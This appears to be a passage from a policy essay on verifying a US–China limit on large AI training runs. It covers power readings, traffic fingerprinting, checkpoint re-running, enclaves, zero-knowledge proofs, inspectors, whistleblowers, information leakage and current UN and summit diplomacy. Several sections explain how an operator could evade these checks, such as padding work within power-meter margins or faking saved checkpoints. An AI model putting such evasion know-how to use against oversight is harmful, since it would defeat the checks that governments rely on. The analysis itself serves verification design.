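| Read power use, when the cheat plans the work to match the expected energy | At least 41% | At most 141 days |
| Read power use and re-run declared work, under the tightest restrictions | 5.9% | 2.7 years |

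Power readings alone are therefore nearly useless against a determined cheat. Even in the last row, a country with twenty such data centres could reach the threshold in 49 days if it could efficiently link the hidden 5.9% of each one. The margin of error has to be small compared with a country's total compute, which keeps growing.

The data moving through a cluster's cables is another source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that taps every cable into and out of a cluster and sends cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic to another site. The auditors never see the data, but they can later challenge the owner to reproduce it and check that the fingerprints match. This makes it much harder to smuggle out the results of a secret job. The device does not cover undeclared clusters.

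Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the work, but Baker and colleagues note that companies would have to redesign the hardware connecting the chips. A tap is also useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

It may be easier to limit the connections between groups of chips than to monitor them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's text but not the constant updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This would suit chips that a country had set aside for running finished models, but not a data centre allowed to train new ones.

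The chips could also keep the log themselves. With a feature called secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could record and sign everything the chip runs. This would be the most precise method, but a state would have to trust chips that its rival owns and may have designed.

### Asking about a particular run

Suppose an operator logs a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That should take about 46 days, but the cameras and power meters show that the chips were busy for 58, which is long enough for 10²⁶ operations. The operator blames faulty equipment. The secretariat wants to know whether the chips ran the declared program, but the operator doesn't want to hand over its code or model weights.

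One option is to re-run part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, and the secretariat picks some of the intervals at random. For each one, it loads the model saved at the start, repeats the declared calculation, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has faked 50, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one, using 6% of the computation of the full run. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating operator might be able to produce saved copies that pass this check without doing the declared work. Researchers have not fully solved this problem.

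Chips also do many rough calculations in parallel, so two honest runs can differ slightly, and someone cheating can hide information in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an inspector who knows the details of the hardware and software can reproduce a trained model's output exactly, even on different chips. The result is a pass or fail. Verifying training would need a similar demonstration.

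The two governments also have to agree on where to repeat the work. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers in a closed room, while the inspected side controls everything around it. Guards search people as they leave, shielding blocks radio signals, and only the agreed result gets out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) instead has each side repeat the calculation on chips it trusts, and the two sides then compare answers.

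Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only a program both sides have approved. The operator's encrypted data goes in, and a signed answer comes out, such as "below the threshold". If the hardware is secure, neither side can see the other's secrets or change the test.

That is a big assumption between rival states. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used an enclave with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report that the enclave was genuine. AVERI knowingly accepted the closed code, but a Chinese inspector probably would not. The trial needed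 less than 5% extra computation, and most of the expense was for legal agreements and code review.

An enclave could also hold an AI auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes one that reads confidential files and answers true-or-false questions about them. The auditor could settle questions that are hard to express mathematically, such as whether a program works as described. But both governments would have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the hardware.

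The last option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that the balls differ. The friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours always knows whether the friend swapped them, but a bluffer would have to guess and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend is eventually convinced that the balls are different but still doesn't know which is red.

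An AI operator commits to its model weights and proves a mathematical claim about them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes existing systems that can prove that a particular model produced an output, or that each step of a training run used the committed data and weights. Another kind of proof takes less computation but shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor picked. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs for language models in which the auditor learns the model's declared architecture, the training objective and the score, but not the weights.

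The proof that takes less computation would not help our secretariat much, because a good score doesn't show how many operations went into the model. Proving every step would show that, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model, and the system overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement for re-running "if and when they become viable". Even a perfect proof about the declared run would not show what the chips did in the other 12 days.

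### Inspectors and staff

The secretariat could ask to see the site under managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors can. Its inspectors would check the chips, seals and cameras, look at the repair records, and ask technicians about the 12 days of faults. They would inevitably learn something about how reliable the data centre was. A stack of broken network switches would support the operator's story but not fully prove it.

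An AI project's staff may be the best source of information about violations. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. These chances are correct only if people decide independently, and a government that frightens one engineer into silence will probably frighten the others.

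To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and rewards. Interviews might draw information from people who did not mean to reveal any, because a large group would struggle to keep a false story consistent. An agreed list of topics would limit what else interviewees revealed. All of these measures will work less well as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about each project.

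If the evidence is still ambiguous, the secretariat could ask for clarification, then for a focused investigation, and finally for a temporary shutdown of the cluster. But our data centre could finish a banned run in 58 days, and one with 200,000 chips could do it in about two weeks. Daley points out that if the other country hears about a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. The secretariat would need evidence during training, so a quarterly report would be too slow.

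### What is ready

Baker and colleagues group these tools into six layers. In a full version, each layer would cover all four parts of the job, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What code and data a chip used | Hard to secure against the chip's owner or maker | Early versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
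| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Wide margins of error | Needs research, and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready |
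| Staff interviews | Any kind of violation | People may lie well | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Hard for other states to check | States already do it |

The three layers that states could use soon all depend on people, and they are weakest against a small, loyal team. The technical layers could take years. If chips turned out to have unfixable flaws, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. This kind of hardware received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, a tiny amount by the industry's standards.

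Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. That may be technically true, but relying on physical access makes an agreement politically harder to reach. An agreement signed now would require more visits to sensitive buildings than one signed after the tools had matured, and rival states have usually refused such visits.

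### Why better monitoring might not help

An April 2026 Lawfare article takes the hopeful view that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without revealing secrets. Daley thinks better monitoring can also leave less room for an agreement.

If the secretariat were told each day whether a large training run was under way, it would have prompt warning of new runs. But a year of daily reports would also show when each run began, how long it lasted and how often it failed. A state that feared such leaks could offer less data, and its rival would then ask for more.

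Whether better AI tools help or hurt verification depends on whether they improve inspectors' knowledge of cheating more than their knowledge of the inspected state's weaknesses. In the earlier model of arms control, a deal was possible if deterring cheating took a 27% chance of detection and the inspected state could safely share enough records to allow a chance of up to 40%. Suppose new AI tools doubled what each record revealed about that state's weaknesses. The state might then share only half as many records, which would cut the chance of detection to about 20%, too low for a deal. If the tools also doubled what each record revealed about cheating, the chance would return to about 40%.

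Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the inspectors to ignore everything else would not be enough. Before anyone relied on such a system, testers would have to measure how much secret information someone could learn by asking it many questions and combining the answers with other data.

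There is some evidence that verification can limit leaks on a small scale. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that it doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Keeping answers very short doesn't guarantee safety either. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm, because the other side can use a tiny leak to learn the fact that matters most. For example, a single yes or no could reveal whether a particular data centre worked for the military.

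Daley describes what could go wrong, but nobody has measured how likely it is. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory was a better monitoring tool, and it made agreement easier because it revealed so little else. Rival states will also watch each other's data centres by satellite with or without a treaty, so a well-designed yes-or-no answer may leak little extra information.

Daley wants laboratories, chip makers, agencies and independent scientists from both sides to test tools for checking AI development together before their governments settle into fixed positions. An international group of seismologists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing, which could start unofficially if necessary.

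### When the threshold stops working

Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. After three years, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The two countries could lower the threshold to match, but a cluster of 2,000 chips could then reach it in less than two months. The secretariat would have to watch clusters 27 times smaller than before, and there would be many more of them.

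A model can also become more capable without a new training run, for example by spending longer on each problem. Daley therefore treats a compute threshold as a warning sign that will need replacing. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely either, but they think verification could give governments time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

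The most detailed proposal for a stricter agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything, and the coalition would try to stop the algorithms from improving. All four authors work at MIRI and believe that building such a system with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction, a view that many researchers consider too pessimistic.

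Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Even DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the speed in our example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. An unmonitored group could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but not the ban.

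The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would need to know what researchers were thinking about, as well as how many chips they used. MIRI's summary describes a paper by Scher that examines ways to check this, including search warrants and automated reviews of training code, with a person brought in only when necessary. Code reviews would expose the methods that companies and states most want to protect, so this agreement would have to come much closer to full transparency for inspectors than a rule about declaring large training runs would.

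Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful technology, could leak sensitive information and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist.

### What global institutions can compel today

No global institution can make a government or company disclose anything about an AI model. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals. Each year the panel summarises existing research, excluding military uses. It can't demand unpublished test results, so a model that a company keeps secret will be missing from its reports unless someone volunteers the information.

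On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't order countries to do this. States would have to agree to admit inspectors with real powers, as they did for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

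The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, comes a little closer to a promise of disclosure. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company could decide that testing was not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the two governments in our example have no obligation under the call, not even a moral one. Like the call, the OECD's reporting framework is voluntary.

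After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by letting one government warn the other quickly, but it does not by itself require either to report an incident. Neither government has agreed to declare its training runs.

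In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

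Even if it were written down, a rule about human control of military decisions would be much harder to check than a rule about large training runs. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but to confirm that an officer had really made a decision, they would have to inspect the command systems the countries would use in a war against each other.
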